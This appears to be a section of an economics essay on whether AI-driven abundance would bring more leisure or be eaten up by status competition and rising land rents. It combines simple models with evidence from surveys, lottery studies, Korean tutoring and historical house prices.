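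Behringer and colleagues used more comparable data on hours for 17 European countries and the United States from 1983 to 2019. A rise of 10 percentage points in the richest 1 per cent's share of income was associated with a 1.7 per cent increase in hours, or about 31 hours a year for someone who works 1,800. That is a small increase for a very large change in inequality, and they do not claim to have shown that inequality caused it.

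The largest study, by Wenxuan Liu, Nicolas Sommet and Hongfei Du, covers 69 countries from 1960 to 2019. It links a one-tenth rise in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to 60 more hours of work a year (Dolan, 2026, *Rising income inequality predicts longer work hours globally, new research finds*). The study also followed 33,083 Americans. When inequality in their state rose, women, Black Americans and people with low incomes worked more, but men worked slightly less. In China, greater inequality within a province went with longer hours only among people registered as urban residents, who are generally better off. The data included no direct measure of envy or status anxiety, and some of the poorer Americans may have worked more simply because they needed the money.

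These effects are small compared with the long-run effect of rising pay. Under Boppart and Krusell's rule, with ν at 0.22, a pay rise of about 16 per cent would cancel a 3.4 per cent increase in hours, and one of 8 per cent would cancel a 1.7 per cent increase. If pay rose tenfold and inequality by one standard deviation, the 40-hour week would shrink to about 25 hours instead of 24. Inequality would lengthen the working week only if most people's pay hardly grew while the rich got much richer. AI could cause this, and it could widen the gap far more than anything in the data, so past estimates may understate the effect on hours.

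### How status goods could use up free time

In Bowles and Park's model, growth that everyone shares does not reduce anyone's leisure. Eaton and Eswaran (2009), in *Well-being and Affluence in the Presence of a Veblen Good*, study economies that produce a status good along with other things. By contrast, they find that as productivity rises, people eventually give up so much leisure to make the status good that it absorbs more than the whole gain in productivity. They conclude that this also destroys social capital, the trust and ties between people.

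A simple model shows how this could happen. Everyone is alike and has one unit of time to divide between work and leisure. A unit of work produces a units of output, which can be ordinary goods or status goods. Each person's satisfaction is

ln(ordinary goods) + ln(leisure) + b × (own status goods − others' status goods)

The number b measures how much a person cares about status. Each extra unit of status goods is worth b to her, however many she has. Each extra unit of ordinary goods is worth less than the last, so she stops adding to them once she has 1/b units and puts everything else she makes into status. Taking a unit of leisure means giving up a units of status goods, which are worth a × b to her, so she keeps only 1/(a × b) of her time free. This applies when a × b is greater than 2. Below 2, ordinary goods are still worth more to her than status goods, so she buys no status goods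 and takes half her time as leisure.

With b at 1, the results are as follows.

| Productivity (a) | Share of time free | Ordinary goods | Status goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 8 |

When productivity rises from 2 to 4, people could keep their old hours and produce one more unit of goods. Instead they give up half their leisure, produce two more units than before and spend both on status. Nobody gains status, because everyone else does the same. Although productivity has doubled, they are all worse off, with the same ordinary goods as before and half the free time.

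This result disappears if people care about the ratio of their status goods to other people's, so that the last term in the model becomes b × ln(own status goods/others' status goods). Leisure is then 1/(2 + b) of their time at any level of productivity. With b at 1, people keep a third of their time free, compared with half if nobody cared about status. Competition still takes up a sixth of their time, but their ordinary goods increase in step with productivity.

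The difference comes from how fast extra status loses its value. In the first version it never does. In the second, someone with twice as many status goods gets half as much from one more, just as with ordinary goods. Other rates are possible. Let one more unit be worth b/s^κ, where s is the amount of status goods a person already has and κ (kappa) measures how fast the value falls. People then choose s so that

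s + (2/b) × s^κ = a

and keep s^κ/(a × b) of their time free. The next table gives the share of time they keep free when b is 1. Doubling a person's status goods reduces the value of one more by 29 per cent when κ is 0.5, and by 75 per cent when κ is 2.

| Productivity (a) | Value never falls (κ = 0) | Falls more slowly than for ordinary goods (κ = 0.5) | Falls at the same rate (κ = 1) | Falls faster (κ = 2) |
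|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

Growth reduces people's free time if they tire of status more slowly than they tire of ordinary goods, and increases it if they tire of status faster. A forecast that AI will lead to an endless race for status therefore requires evidence that people will keep wanting more status after they have had enough of everything else, not just evidence that they care about it.

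In *Resource allocation, affluence and deadweight loss when relative consumption matters*, Eaton and Matheson (2013) describe a sufficient condition on people's tastes under which status goods crowd out both leisure and ordinary consumption, so that people become less satisfied as the economy grows richer. Not all tastes lead to this result.

Eaton and Matheson also find that it matters whether people become richer because their labour is more productive or because resources are. The simple model suggests why. Suppose productivity is 10, b is 1 and everyone receives five units of goods without working for them. If people care about ratios, their free time rises from a third to a half. If the value of status never falls, they spend the whole gift on status goods and their free time stays at 10 per cent, whereas a rise in productivity would reduce it. The earlier contrast between a raise and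 a gift therefore still holds when people compete for status.

### What history and a laboratory suggest about the value of status

The long decline in working hours favours the milder versions of the model. Bowles and Park accept that conspicuous consumption has not crowded out leisure since Veblen wrote. But history cannot rule out the harsh version altogether. In that version people buy no status goods until productivity passes a threshold, and Eaton and Eswaran say only that the status good "eventually" dominates. Its defenders can always say that the threshold is still ahead, but people already buy plenty of status goods, which suggests that rich countries passed any such threshold long ago.

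Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, studied competition for status more directly. Participants earned money by doing a task and could spend some of it on digital decals, whose only use was to be seen by others in their group. In later rounds, they could change their purchases after seeing what the others had bought. Participants spent about a dollar more for each dollar increase in the others' average spending. They also spent more when the others knew who they were.

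The results best fit a model in which people compare themselves with each member of the group, and extending a lead over someone matters less the larger the lead already is. But this may do nothing to protect leisure. When everybody spends more together, nobody's lead grows, so getting slightly ahead may be worth as much as it was before, and the race could continue endlessly.

However, people who earned more in the experiment did not spend noticeably more on decals, whereas in the harsh version all extra income goes into status. The experiment cannot settle which version is right, because laboratory sums are too small to show what people would want if they were ten times richer.

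The experiment also offers evidence on whether people care about their rank or about how far ahead others are. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on conspicuous consumption, shows that the effects of inequality depend on which one they care about. If a shop assistant cares only about how many people are ahead of her, she has no reason to mind when a billionaire's fortune doubles, because her rank stays the same. Bowles and Park's prediction depends on her caring about how far ahead they are. If participants in the experiment had cared only about rank, they would have spent just enough to overtake the next person, but Freer and colleagues found that they rarely did.

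### Saving for future status

The models described so far leave out saving. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, object that people who care about their standing today will also care about it in the future. A family that buys an expensive car improves its position this year but will have less to spend later and may fall behind. The wish for status therefore gives people a reason to save as well as to spend.

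Suppose first that working hours are fixed, and that whenever someone gains a unit of satisfaction by spending more, other people lose half a unit in total because they compare less well with her. Her spending is then worth only half as much to society as it is to her, whether she spends now or in ten years' time. Because she overvalues present and future spending by the same factor, she saves as much as she would if she took everyone's feelings into account.

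Arrow and Dasgupta prove that this holds whenever the loss to others is a constant fraction of the spender's gain. In practice, the fraction may not be constant. If people care more about status as they get richer, the loss to others will become a larger fraction of the gain over time. People will then overvalue future spending, so competition for status would lead them to save too much rather than spend too much now.

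The result changes when people can choose their hours and others cannot see their leisure. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln(own consumption) − ½ × ln(others' consumption) + ln(leisure)

When she decides alone, she works half of her time and, like everyone else, ignores the harm her spending does to others. If they could all agree on their hours, they would each work only a third of their time and be happier, because nobody loses standing when everyone cuts consumption together. Arrow and Dasgupta prove more generally that in an economy that has settled into a steady state, people consume more, work longer and build up more capital than would be best for them.

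That is overwork, but hours don't rise with productivity. In this example, people work half of their time however productive they are. A society could be moving toward a 20-hour week and still be overworking if its members would all have preferred 15 hours. So evidence that people overwork doesn't show that AI will make them work more.

Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2015), in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, dispute Arrow and Dasgupta's more reassuring result about saving. That result requires all consumption to be visible, and much of it isn't. Others can see a car or a watch, but not a good mattress or a pension adviser. People overvalue visible goods because part of the benefit comes at other people's expense, which isn't true of hidden goods. Quintana-Domeque and Turino prove that when some goods are hidden, the market outcome can never be the best one. If working hours are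 fixed, people buy too many visible goods and too few hidden ones.

This objection seems right, but it does not show how large the waste is. Quintana-Domeque and Turino cite an estimate that visible goods (clothing, jewellery and cars) make up 12 per cent of spending in the United States. If people competed for status only through these goods, the competition could waste at most about an eighth of what Americans spend. But the list leaves out housing, and the share could grow if AI made cheap the necessities that other people don't see.

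### If leisure became a mark of status

Arrow and Dasgupta's finding that people overwork depends on leisure being hard to see. When others can see it, one person's free time can make them feel deprived, just as her spending can. Suppose, as before, that others lose half of what a person gains from spending, and that they now also lose a quarter of what she gains from leisure. Everyone would then be best off working 40 per cent of the time, instead of a third. People still choose to work 50 per cent, so they overwork by less than before. If others lose the same fraction of her gains from leisure as from spending, people no longer overwork. If leisure causes more envy than spending, people take too much time off.

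The amount of leisure people take also depends on how much esteem it brings them. In the earlier model with ratios, people who competed only through status goods kept a third of their time free. If they competed just as strongly over leisure, they would keep half, the same as people who did not care about status. But they would still waste half of what they produced on status goods.

Veblen expected consumption to become a more useful display of status than leisure. As Bowles and Park explain his argument, people in a modern city live among strangers who can see what they own but know little about how they spend their days. *Veblen in Reverse* (2009), a study based on time diaries, finds that leisure has declined in recent decades relative to paid and unpaid work combined, and suggests that one possible reason is a reversal of the old link between status and leisure. If being busy now brings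 more esteem than having free time, competition for status lengthens working hours in two ways, because people gain standing from both the work and what it buys.

Even if leisure came back into fashion, people might not work much less. Arrow and Dasgupta note that much of today's leisure involves conspicuous consumption, such as travel and entertainment. A month on a yacht takes free time, but most people would have to work for years to pay for it. People could show off cheap leisure without earning more first, but it would impress others only if free time were hard to get. If AI put many people out of work, a month off might suggest that someone had lost her job.

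## How much people care about relative position

The models of status competition give such different forecasts partly because they make different assumptions about how much people mind when others have more. Economists have studied this using surveys, data on well-being, and evidence of what people do when a neighbour suddenly becomes richer.

One number makes many of their results comparable. Suppose a woman gets a 10 per cent raise and feels better off, and then everyone else gets 10 per cent too. Call the fraction of her gain that she now loses the comparison share, or s. A simple way to write this is

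satisfaction = ln(own income) − s × ln(others' income)

If s is zero, a person doesn't care what others earn. If s is one, a rise in everyone's income makes nobody happier. Arrow and Dasgupta's result about overwork holds for any s between zero and one, but the amount of overwork depends on how large s is.

### Choosing between imagined worlds

In the best-known survey, *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

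That choice halves a person's own income but cuts other people's income to an eighth, which is three halvings. She gains only if s is more than a third. About half the respondents made that choice, so the typical comparison share in this group was about a third.

Solnick and Hemenway also asked people to choose between two weeks of holiday while others had one, and four weeks while others had eight. The proportions were the same as in the income question, but only about a fifth chose the shorter holiday. People seem to care much less about how their free time compares with others' than about how their income does. If so, they probably work too much. In Arrow and Dasgupta's example, people work half of their time. If the comparison share is a third for spending and zero for leisure, they would all be better off working 40 per cent of their time, which is like cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours.

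Later surveys mostly find the same difference, though it is not always as large. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two of them. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that a random sample of Swedes cared a lot about relative position in income and cars, but not in leisure or car safety. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) also found that relative position mattered more for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, but it still mattered considerably for holidays.

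*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024), the largest of these surveys, questioned 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or say that they had no preference. Only 32.8 per cent chose the lower income, although anyone with a comparison share above about 0.26 should have done so. Most Germans therefore seem to care less about relative income than the Harvard group did. For leisure, 25.3 per cent chose less free time but more than others had, so the gap between income and leisure was 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 30 at Harvard.

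The true gap in Germany may be wider. Behringer and colleagues found that people who believe hard work pays off were more likely to choose the world with less free time, perhaps because they like to work rather than because they want to be ahead. People who were unhappy with their income may also have chosen the larger sum because they needed it. Their child's IQ was the only one of the survey's six items for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

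Respondents were making hypothetical choices, with nothing at stake. Some may also have been thinking about more than status. They were told that prices would stay the same, but someone who imagines living among people with twice her income may reasonably expect them to outbid her for a house. She could worry about this competition for a good in fixed supply without feeling any envy.

### Other people's pay and well-being

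Erzo Luttmer (2005) compared Americans' reported well-being with their neighbours' earnings, using surveys from 1987–88 and 1992–94. As Arrow and Dasgupta report, he found that people with the same income felt worse off where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced well-being about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, which implies a comparison share close to one.

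Luttmer's "neighbours", however, were everyone in an area of at least 100,000 people. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses Gallup data to separate people's own ZIP codes from the wider metropolitan area. Higher incomes in the wider area went with lower well-being, but higher incomes in the same ZIP code went with higher well-being. Rich neighbours may help pay for better schools and parks, while a rich region is expensive to live in. Some of the harm Luttmer measured may therefore come from high prices rather than envy.

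Blanchflower and Oswald (2004) give a lower estimate, also from American surveys. As Arrow and Dasgupta report it, a rise in everyone's income would improve a person's well-being two-thirds as much as the same rise in her income alone. That is a comparison share of a third, the same as the typical share in the Harvard survey.

Studies of pay transparency come closer to showing cause and effect, because people learn what others earn while nobody's pay changes. In 2001 Norwegian newspapers put the country's tax records online, where anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the difference in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 per cent. David Card and three colleagues (2012) told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than the median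 for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job, while those who earned more than the median did not become measurably more satisfied.

### Whether economic growth makes people happier

Richard Easterlin (1974) argued that economic growth does not make people happier, as we would expect if comparison with others removed the whole benefit of a raise. Within a country, rich people say they are happier than poor people, but average happiness does not rise as the country grows richer. Clark and co-authors (2008), whom Arrow and Dasgupta cite, found that average life satisfaction in several European countries stayed roughly constant after 1973 while real incomes rose sharply.

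This pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, could arise because people get used to what they have, rather than because they compare themselves with others. Arrow and Dasgupta point out that the difference matters for policy, because a person's new car harms others if it makes her neighbours discontented, but not if she just gets used to it.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) dispute the Easterlin paradox. Using data from many more countries than Easterlin had, they found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied, and they found no income level at which the benefit stops. Satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If people compare themselves only with their compatriots, and a third of income's effect on satisfaction comes from that comparison, the slope between countries should be a third flatter than the slope within them.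 If the whole effect comes from comparison, the slope between countries should disappear. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that absolute income matters a good deal and relative income less.

They also found that happiness tends to rise as countries' economies grow, although the United States is an exception. Easterlin and co-authors (2010) replied that happiness rises and falls with income through booms and slumps, but that the two are not linked over periods of ten years or more.

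The argument about trends is still unresolved, partly because small changes in survey wording can hide or create a trend. The comparison between countries is better evidence against a share of one, but it isn't conclusive because rich countries also tend to have better health care and government. A share of about a third fits the American evidence fairly well. At that level, a general rise in income would still make people better off, but by less than each would expect from their own raise.

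### What the neighbours of lottery winners buy

Lotteries can show whether comparison affects spending, because chance decides whose neighbours become richer. Evidence about well-being cannot show this, since people can feel envious without changing what they do.

A player's ticket number in the Dutch Postcode Lottery is her postcode. Each week the lottery draws a code, which covers 19 households on average, and pays €12,500 before tax for every ticket held there. One of the winners also gets a new BMW. About a third of the households in a typical winning code have tickets, and their winnings are worth about eight months' income on average. For *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008), Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues surveyed households in winning postcodes and others nearby six months after the draw and received 2,011 replies.

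*The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) reports that non-players living next door to winners spent more on cars. In 2008 the researchers had reported that households without a winning ticket were more likely to buy a car if they lived next door to a winner. These households were also more likely to start a major renovation of the outside of their home if many households in their postcode had won. Arrow and Dasgupta, citing a 2007 draft of the study, say that winning had essentially no effect on what neighbours bought.

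This weakens one of Arrow and Dasgupta's reasons for thinking that relative concerns might have no visible effect on behaviour, though it does not affect their proofs. The Dutch results reverse the puzzle they set out to explain, because neighbours bought more cars but did not report being less happy.

Spending on cars and the outsides of houses fits the status explanation, because other people can see them. But non-players in a winning postcode also know they would have won if they had bought a ticket, so some may have bought a car to console themselves.

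Regret is a less likely explanation for the results of *Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2018), which studied lottery wins by individuals in one Canadian province. It compared large wins with small ones in postal codes with a median of 13 households. A win of C$29,229, the median yearly income in the sample, raised the number of bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours by 6.6 per cent over the next three years, or about one extra bankruptcy for every 33 such wins.

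Neighbours of people who won large sums borrowed more. Among the neighbours who went bankrupt, those living near bigger winners had more valuable houses and cars, but not more valuable furniture. They also held more risky investments, perhaps because some had gambled on catching up. The extra borrowing came from people with good credit records, so lenders seem to have refused some of the others.

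The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2016), estimated that each C$1,000 of winnings raised neighbours' bankruptcies by 2.4 per cent. The 2018 figure works out at about 0.23 per cent, roughly a tenth as much.

Neighbours can also spend more because the lucky household shares its money. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Angelucci and De Giorgi, who found that when some households received government cash, their neighbours also spent more, partly using gifts. Sharing might explain some of the Dutch car purchases, but it would make bankruptcies rarer, not more common.

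### Expenditure cascades and bigger houses

A lottery winner affects a few households, but Robert Frank, Adam Seth Levine and Oege Dijk (2014) argue that the same response can spread through a whole society, in what they call an expenditure cascade. It works like Bowles and Park's downward cascade, except that people pay for the extra spending by saving less or borrowing, rather than by working longer.

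Suppose three households earn $200,000, $100,000 and $50,000 a year. The richest spends 80 per cent of its income. Each of the others spends 72 per cent of its own income plus a tenth of what the household above it spends.

| Household's income | Yearly saving at first | Yearly saving after the top income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000, then $400,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
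| $50,000 | $5,200 | $3,600 |

The middle household goes from saving $12,000 a year to borrowing $4,000, although its own income has not changed. The effect on the bottom household is much smaller because only a tenth of the extra spending is passed on at each step.

Frank and his co-authors found that bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes increased more in American states and large counties where inequality grew faster. Bertrand and Morse (2016), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, also found more bankruptcies in states and years with higher top incomes. But local inequality may have other causes that also push people into debt. Coibion and co-authors, by contrast, found that poor households in more unequal areas owe less than poor households elsewhere. They think banks in those areas are less willing to lend to poor households. If so, some people may want to keep up but be unable to borrow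 the money.

Housing gives the clearest estimate of the harm a spending cascade might do. Clément Bellet notes in *The Paradox of the Joneses* (2017) that American suburban houses have grown much larger while owners' satisfaction with them has hardly changed. He combined the American Housing Survey for 1984 to 2009 with records of about three million suburban houses. He found that when builders put up bigger houses in a suburb, existing owners became less satisfied with their own homes and thought them worth less. They were also more likely to move to or build a larger one and to take out a bigger mortgage.

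Bellet estimates that without this rivalry, American households' mortgage debt on the eve of the 2008 financial crisis would have been lower by 25 per cent of their yearly income, or $15,000 for a family earning $60,000. He followed the same households over time, which rules out that more competitive people just choose suburbs with big houses. But builders also put up big houses where they expect prices to rise, and expected price rises are another reason to borrow. The national figure also assumes that effects within suburbs can be added up across the country. And a family may enjoy a spare bedroom whatever the neighbours have, so a larger house isn't all waste.

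### Tutoring and birth rates in South Korea

In South Korea, parents compete through their children's education. About three-quarters of schoolchildren take private lessons, many of them at evening schools called hagwons, where some teenagers stay until midnight. Families spend an average of 9.2 per cent of their income on education for each child, although most children go to public schools. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, argue that this spending is one reason Koreans have so few children.

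Korean regions changed their late-night curfews on hagwons (private tutoring schools) at different times and by different amounts, which made it possible to test whether families respond to one another. The changes mainly affected the children of richer families. Where richer families spent less on private lessons as a result, poorer families also spent less, although few of their children attended late at night. This fits the idea that parents try to keep up with one another. But lower demand from richer families might also have made lessons cheaper, so that poorer families paid less for the same amount of tutoring.

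Kim and colleagues then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each. Parents care how well educated their children are compared with other people's, so they spend more on each child and therefore have fewer. Without the comparison, Koreans in the model would have 28 per cent more children. The effect is strongest among the poor, who spend a larger part of their income on lessons. In the poorest fifth of families, the share with no children would fall from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

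The researchers fitted the model to women born between 1970 and 1975, who had 1.9 children on average, so the estimated 28 per cent increase means about half a child more per woman. By 2022, South Korea's birth rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. The same increase would raise that only to about 1.0, so the rivalry over education can explain only part of the low birth rate.

They also calculated that the best policy for today's parents would combine a 22 per cent tax on private education with a child allowance of about $61 a month for 18 years. Parents would spend 39 per cent less on education and have 11 per cent more children. But later generations would be less educated, produce less and, on average, be worse off than without the policy. Tutoring in the model is therefore partly competition for rank and partly a real investment, and a government cannot easily discourage one without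 the other.

Korea may be an extreme case, but Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) have extended the argument to a broader set of countries. Even if AI tutors cost almost nothing, parents in any country who wanted their children to be ahead could still compete by having them study longer.

### Whether comparison changes how much people work

There is much less direct research on work. People tend to work longer hours in more unequal countries, which fits the idea that they work to keep up with others, but this link cannot show why any particular person worked longer.

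Neumark and Postlewaite (1998) found that an American woman was 16 to 25 per cent more likely to have a paid job if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. Comparing sisters is useful because people usually know how their sisters live and did not choose them. But a husband's low pay is also a reason for his wife to work, so the result depends on how well the researchers accounted for the couple's own income.

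An experiment by Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2022) gives more direct evidence. They asked 2,060 employees of a large Asian bank to guess what their managers and their colleagues at the same level earned, and told a randomly chosen half of them the truth. Then they tracked how long everyone spent in the office. Employees worked about 1.5 per cent longer when they learned that managers earned 10 per cent more than they had thought, but about 9.4 per cent less when they learned the same about colleagues at their own level.

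People who could hope for managers' jobs responded most strongly to managers' pay. This supports Bell and Freeman's argument about promotions, which does not require envy. The response to colleagues' pay is the opposite of what Bowles and Park's model predicts, but it may not occur outside the workplace. Someone who finds that her employer pays an equal colleague more can punish the employer by doing less, but she has nobody to punish when a neighbour buys a bigger car.

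The evidence that comparison with others changes what people buy is stronger than the evidence that it makes them work more. People who want to keep up can borrow, save less or give up things that nobody sees instead of working more, and many cannot choose their hours.

### Choosing whom to compare with

People have some choice about whom they compare themselves with. Someone who feels poor in an expensive suburb can move to a cheaper one, and an employee who hates being the worst paid in her office can take a job where she is closer to the top. Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people make such choices all the time, and that those who stay near the bottom of a firm receive higher pay to compensate for their low rank. If he is right, people have accepted part of the harm from low rank in exchange for money.

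People can also win admiration in many ways. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people protect their self-esteem by valuing different things, so a society with many measures of success need not have a large group of people who feel like failures. A middling accountant may be the best climber in her club. She still competes for rank there, but in her free time, and her rivals don't need to earn more to keep up with her. If most competition were like this, people could care about status as much as ever and still work less as they became richer.

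This works only when people can leave the contest without losing anything else. A family may not care about having a smaller house than its neighbours, but if house prices decide which school the children attend, it still has to match what other families spend. Universities with limited places also compare all applicants, including those whose parents dislike competition. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which parents do not care how their child compares with others but want the child to win one of a limited number of university places. Most of the results hardly changed, although taxing education had little effect on the number of births in this version.

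## What happens to the price of goods that cannot be multiplied

If AI makes food, clothes and entertainment cheap, people may use the money they save to bid against one another for goods in fixed supply, such as city-center land or places at a particular school. The owners would then collect more scarcity rent, which is income above any production cost that comes from owning something in limited supply.

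The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that growth benefits landowners most because the supply of land is fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply his argument to AI. They expect that as machine work becomes cheap, "rents migrate to what remains scarce", such as reliable data and insurance against AI's mistakes.

### When cheap goods raise rents

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, proves that rents rise only if people end up spending less on the goods that have become cheap. In the model, people own a basic resource, which they can use directly or turn into automated goods. They also own a fixed-supply good, such as land, which they rent to one another. Each person's satisfaction is

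v(automated goods) + β × ln(land) + γ × ln(resource used directly)

The numbers β and γ measure how much people value land and the resource, and v stands for the benefit they get from automated goods. An extra dollar spent on land is worth β divided by what a person already spends on land, and an extra dollar on the resource is worth γ divided by what she already spends on it. She does best when both extra dollars are worth the same, so she spends β/γ times as much on land as on the resource.

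Let M be the total amount of the resource, X the quantity of automated goods and q their price. People use up qX of the resource to make automated goods, which leaves M − qX to use directly. Adding up what everyone spends on land gives

total scarcity rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Suppose β equals γ and M is 100. If people spend 40 on automated goods, rent is 60. They pay this 60 on top of the 100 and receive it back as owners, so rent moves money between people without using anything up. If spending on automated goods falls to 10, rent rises to 90. If each automated good gets cheaper but people buy so many more that spending on them grows to 70, rent falls to 30.

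Which of these happens depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. Song measures this by the curvature of v, ρ (rho), which works like κ in the earlier model of status goods. The higher ρ is, the faster the value of an extra unit falls as people have more. When ρ is 1, doubling what people have halves that value. The table applies Song's condition to an economy where everyone is alike and automated goods initially take 40.

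| Case | Price of automated goods | Quantity bought | Spending on them | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| People tire quickly (ρ = 2) | 1/24 | 240 | 10 | 90 |
| In between (ρ = 1) | 1/10 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| People tire slowly (ρ = 0.5) | 1/7 | 490 | 70 | 30 |

In the second row, people buy six times as much as before but spend only a quarter as much, because the price has fallen so far. They use the savings to bid for goods that cannot be multiplied. In the last row, they buy about twelve times as much at a seventh of the price, so they spend more in total and have less left to bid with.

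Song's figures come from simulations, not data, and follow the same pattern. On a scale where the price of the scarce good cannot exceed 10, a 100,000-fold rise in productivity raises the price by 7.1 when ρ is 1.8, leaves it unchanged when ρ is 1, and lowers it by 3.7 when ρ is 0.6.

Even when cheap goods raise rent, the increase is limited. If people in the example spent nothing on automated goods, rent would be 100, two-thirds more than at the start. Rent could rise further only if M grew. If AI also doubled M and people divided it in the same proportions, rent would double, whatever happened to the price of automated goods.

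Nobody has measured ρ for the goods AI might make cheap. For a fixed list of goods it is probably above 1, because extra units of the same good, such as a second washing machine, soon add little. But the economist Philip Trammell argues in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) that inventors keep finding new goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace, and that AI will invent more of them. If so, people could keep spending much of their income on automated goods.

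The model also makes several simplifications that could change the result. It has only one fixed-supply good, and nobody wants it for status. It also assumes that competition forces the price of automated goods down to their cost, but a monopoly could keep the price high and collect the gain that would otherwise go to landowners.

### Who gets the scarce good

Making everyone richer cannot give everyone more of a fixed-supply good, so what matters is how people share it out. Song finds that after people have bought their automated goods, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average:

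share of the scarce good = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership

Purchasing power here means what a person has left after buying automated goods, not counting rent from the scarce good. The weight δ (delta) is β/(β + γ), so when β equals γ, a person's share of purchasing power and share of land ownership count equally. A tenant with 2 per cent of purchasing power and no land gets the use of 1 per cent of the land. A retired landowner who has 1 per cent of purchasing power and owns 3 per cent of the land gets the use of 2 per cent, twice as much as the tenant, with half the purchasing power.

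Dividing land equally therefore does not always make access to it more equal. Suppose one of two people has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 20 per cent of the land, and the other has the reverse. At first, each uses half the land. If a reform gives each of them half the land to own, the first person's use rises to 65 per cent of the land and the second's falls to 35. Equal division makes access less equal only where people with little purchasing power own much of the land. Where the same people have most of both, which is more common, it reduces inequality.

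Giving money to poorer people lowers the price of a scarce good only if they spend less of each extra dollar on it than the people who paid for the transfer would have.

Higher rents would also affect how much people want to work. For an owner, extra rent is like the student's $1,000 gift, and the income effect gives her a reason to work less. Her tenant becomes poorer and has a reason to work more. Higher rents could therefore increase both leisure among landowners and overwork among tenants.

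### Land and house prices since 1870

House prices offer a long record of what happens to a scarce good as other things become cheaper. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger collected them for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices in the 1960s were on average not much higher than just before the First World War, but between 1950 and 2012 they rose 3.3-fold.

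To find out how much of this came from land, Knoll and colleagues treated a house as a building on a plot:

growth in house prices = (growth in land prices)^α × (growth in building costs)^(1−α)

Here α (alpha) is land's share of a home's value, which they put at about half. Building costs rose 1.5-fold, and they calculate that land prices rose 7.5-fold. Land's contribution to the rise in house prices is 0.5 × ln(7.5)/ln(3.3), or 84 per cent. The figure is 76 per cent if land is a quarter of a home's value and 92 per cent if it is three-quarters. Across countries, land's contribution ranges from 73 per cent in Britain to 96 per cent in Finland.

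The method treats any increase in house prices that doesn't come from building costs as an increase in land prices, even if cheap mortgages or limits on building caused it. But in four countries with separate records of land prices, the recorded prices closely match the calculated ones.

The post-war rise looks like what Ricardo predicted, but between 1870 and 1914 land prices stayed flat even though incomes grew. *No price like home*, an earlier draft of the same paper, attributes this to falling transport costs. Railways and trams let people live further from their work, which increased the amount of useful land. Driverless cars might do the same if they made long journeys easier to bear.

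House prices may also overstate how much scarcity rent has grown, because a buyer pays for many years of future housing at once. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) accept in *America's Housing Supply Problem* that rents in the most expensive American cities have often risen much less than prices.

In San Francisco, both are now rising fast. Ludden (2026), in *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, describes soaring prices and bidding wars between tenants as people who have made money from AI look for homes. ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026) reports that the seller of one house listed at $6.5 million accepted more than $8 million. These cases show new money pushing up prices in a city with few spare homes. The buyers have more to spend because they earned more, not because other goods became cheap, so this does not yet test Song's condition.

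### What building rules add

The supply of homes in a city depends on law as well as geography. Gyourko and Krimmel (2021), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, estimate how much building rules add to the price of land. They compare what a builder pays for a plot with permission to put a house on it to what a homeowner would pay to extend their garden by the same area.

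Suppose a homeowner values a quarter acre of her garden at $100,000 and a builder would pay $500,000 for it. She should sell, and owners like her should keep selling until the two prices meet. If the rules forbid her to split her plot, the $400,000 gap remains. Gyourko and Krimmel found a typical gap about that large in the San Francisco area, using sales of vacant land from 2013 to 2018. In Los Angeles, New York and Seattle it was between $150,000 and $200,000. They found no meaningful gap in Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix, which were growing strongly. Gaps were larger where a separate survey had found stricter rules.

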